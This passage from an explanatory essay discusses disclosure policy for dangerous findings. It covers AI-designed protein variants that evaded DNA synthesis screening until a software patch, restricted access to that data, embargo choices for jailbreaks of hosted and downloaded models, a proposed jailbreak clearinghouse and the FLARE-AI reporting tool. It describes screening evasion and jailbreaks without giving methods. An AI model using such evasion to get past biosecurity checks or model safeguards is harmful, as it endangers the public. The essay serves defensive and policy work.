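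| Test | Share of disguised versions detected |
|---|---|
| Ricin, original software | Almost none |
| All 72 proteins, original software | Varied widely, with some programs flagging very few |
| All 72 proteins, patched software | 97% on average, among versions most likely to work |

The 97% figure comes from *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a draft that Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues released in December 2024. If the software judged each version independently, an attacker who ordered ten would have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one past it. But the software would almost certainly flag several of the others, which would give the company good reason to look into the customer.

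Nobody made any of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce versions that both work and evade the patched software. The original danger may therefore have been smaller than the first test implied, and critics said roughly the same about the VX molecules. The fix still seems to have been worth making because it was quick.

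In about July 2024, after ten months of confidential work, the group told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 DNA companies and other organisations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board and took part in the project, said that members were grateful. But any company outside the original group could have been using the old software during those ten months, leaving it exposed if an attacker found the weakness first. If the chance of an attacker finding it were 5% a month, the chance over ten months would be about 40%.

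### Deciding what to publish

The fix took two weeks at most, but deciding what to publish took at least a year and a half. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who works at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, said the team heard strong voices for and against publication. Some of those consulted thought the worst case was so catastrophic that scientists should never share this sort of information. Others said nobody could build defences without it.

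The team chose to withhold some details and explain why, but the reviewers at *Science* asked for some of them. The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Ekins and his colleagues had earlier faced reviewers who wanted them to remove more. Both responses were reasonable, because reviewers have to judge whether a result is sound as well as whether it is safe to print, and leaving out details can make a paper safer but harder to verify.

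The team then asked whether each item in its material would make an attacker's work easier than starting from free tools. Much of it wouldn't, so *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) includes a good deal that the earlier draft left out. The team sorted the riskier material into three tiers of rising concern: the disguised sequences, the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code for the whole process.

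Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers who want this material apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, institution and intended use. An expert committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian says most people with a legitimate purpose should get access, and anyone refused is told the reasons and can challenge them. The rules provide for releasing the material if it becomes less dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

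The Paraphrase scheme settled several questions that the health department had failed to resolve in 2012, including who would store the data and who would judge future applicants. Its job was also easier, because the DNA companies already had their patch and nobody's safety depended on a quick answer from the committee. A list for the bird-flu papers would have had to reach public-health laboratories in many countries, some of which had supplied the viruses and might have resented having to apply. The scheme was also paid for by a company that could easily afford it, while few university laboratories could endow a committee for every sensitive paper.

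The team used the scheme again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), and IBBIS holds the sensitive data from that study too. They tested whether the patched software could recognise disguised proteins ordered in short pieces. Two of the four programs did well without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Because mostly the same people ran both studies, this doesn't show that other scientists will adopt the scheme, although Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to some who might.

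The study also warns that the fix won't last. If AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, software that looks for resemblance will fail. Diggans would like someone to repeat the original exercise every six months.

### When there is nothing to patch

The Paraphrase team was lucky that a small number of companies could protect everybody by updating their software. A toxin designed on a computer can't poison anyone until somebody makes it, and most people who want to make one have to order DNA. Similarly, an AI company that runs a model on its own computers can block a jailbreak for every user once it learns about it.

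It can't do that for copies people have downloaded, so a finder who waits three months and then publishes the method has only postponed the harm. The same applies to the AI tutor's skill at coaching beginners, if the company has released the weights. In these cases an embargo helps only if somebody uses the time to build a defence elsewhere.

| Finding | What people can do during the embargo | What the finder could publish afterwards |
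|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a model that only its developer runs | The developer blocks it | The method, after checking that the block works |
| Jailbreak of a downloaded model | Likely targets improve their defences | That it exists and how serious it is |
| Dangerous skill in a downloaded model | DNA suppliers and others tighten their checks | The results of the test, but not the materials |
| Flaw in widely used cryptography | Everyone replaces the cryptography | The method, once few people depend on the old version |

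In the cryptography case, the finder has to announce the flaw's existence at the start, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

A finder can still set a deadline when there is no fix, but should threaten to publish something other than the method. The two researchers could tell a developer that in three months they will announce that its model has a serious weakness and describe what the company has done about it. This would embarrass a company that had done nothing, without helping attackers much. The company could say the researchers were exaggerating, and outsiders who hadn't seen the evidence would struggle to decide whom to believe. The threat would be stronger if an independent body had seen the jailbreak and could confirm that it worked.

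Embargoes may also need to be shorter for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone could look up. If the chance that an attacker rediscovers a jailbreak is 30% a month instead of 5%, the chance over a three-month embargo is 66%. The embargo should be shorter than that if the developer can block the technique in days.

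### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade each report on a standard scale with help from outside specialists. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government offices at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how long each developer took to fix its models.

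The grading matters because developers now do it themselves, often by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Anthropic has published a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but no similar scale is in general use yet for jailbreaks that help with weapons. An outside grader would be more believable, though less so if it relied on the same developers for funding. Publishing how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks would probably do more than the rewards to make developers hurry, because a slow company would look bad beside a fast one.

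FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that researchers from several American universities and other organisations launched on July 1, 2026, already does a small part of this job. Its designers found that existing systems differed in almost every way. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The designers also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A conscientious person who finds a flaw might therefore have to contact a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

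A finder using FLARE-AI fills in one form, with only six required answers. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool won't accept because even possessing it can be a crime. The tool then produces a report in a standard format and suggests developers, security agencies and databases to send it to, and the finder chooses among them. At launch the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations, so most finders would have had to download the report and send it themselves.

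Sending a report to more people protects more models but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance that at least one of twelve recipients leaks it is about 22%. That risk may be worth accepting when all twelve can fix something. Including a public incident database makes little sense while the jailbreak still works, so a finder should check the suggested list of recipients carefully before sending the report. The finder could send it to developers first and to databases after the fix.

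FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of reports unless the finder sends them somewhere, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for thieves. This also limits its role: it doesn't grade reports, enforce embargoes or follow up with developers who haven't answered, and it relies on recipients such as CERT/CC for coordination. A US House bill described in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the standards agency NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and support a national database of AI flaws. Such a database would make it easier to notice that several models share a weakness, but it would need much better protection than a web form.

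### Who gets in, and who can check

Restricted access gives power to whoever controls it. Anthropic chose which partners could use Mythos under Project Glasswing, and Ekins decided that nobody would see his VX list. IBBIS improves on this by having a committee and published rules. But it isn't entirely independent of the paper whose data it guards, because Microsoft endowed the scheme and IBBIS employs Alexanian, one of the co-authors. A scientist who suspects the team exaggerated the danger would have to ask IBBIS for the evidence. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated a critic unfairly. It would still be better if people with no connection to a paper decided who could test it, and published how many applicants they had turned down and why.

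Security can also be an excuse for secrecy. In 2024 *Nature* published a paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and at first let the company withhold the code, despite a policy that authors should share it. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind cited its commercial interests in an interview, while the paper gave safety as the reason for holding back parts of the model. Undark reported that company staff and one anonymous outside expert had assessed the decision. Both reasons may have been sincere, but readers could not tell how much of the secrecy was necessary for safety.

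Vetting also tends to favour people at well-known institutions. IBBIS asks applicants for an affiliation or a good explanation for not having one, which could discourage an independent researcher or someone at a small laboratory in a poorer country. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which applies a similar idea to software, says security has to be balanced against fair access. Delay may matter even more in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers a proposal to restrict the riskiest data about pathogens, and suggests the restrictions might have covered much of the early research on how the virus enters human cells. Vaccine designers needed that research quickly, so a scheme for emergencies would have to approve people in advance.

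Even when the vetting is fair, the public can't fully check a finding whose data is restricted. Scientists who get the data promise confidentiality, so one who finds a mistake may not be free to point it out publicly. Alexanian said that people who had signed a set of commitments on using AI responsibly in protein design found the Paraphrase results much more convincing than earlier warnings because the results came with data. Readers who can't see the data have to trust the authors, the committee or both. A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes help with a mathematical claim, but nobody can write one for a trial of how well beginners learn.

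The two researchers could get some of the benefit of an open check by giving their full materials to a scientist who thinks such warnings are overblown. They would agree beforehand that the sceptic could publish a verdict without their approval, as long as it left out the jailbreak and the details of the laboratory tasks. If the sceptic repeated the trial and the beginners did no better with the model than with textbooks, the public would learn that too.
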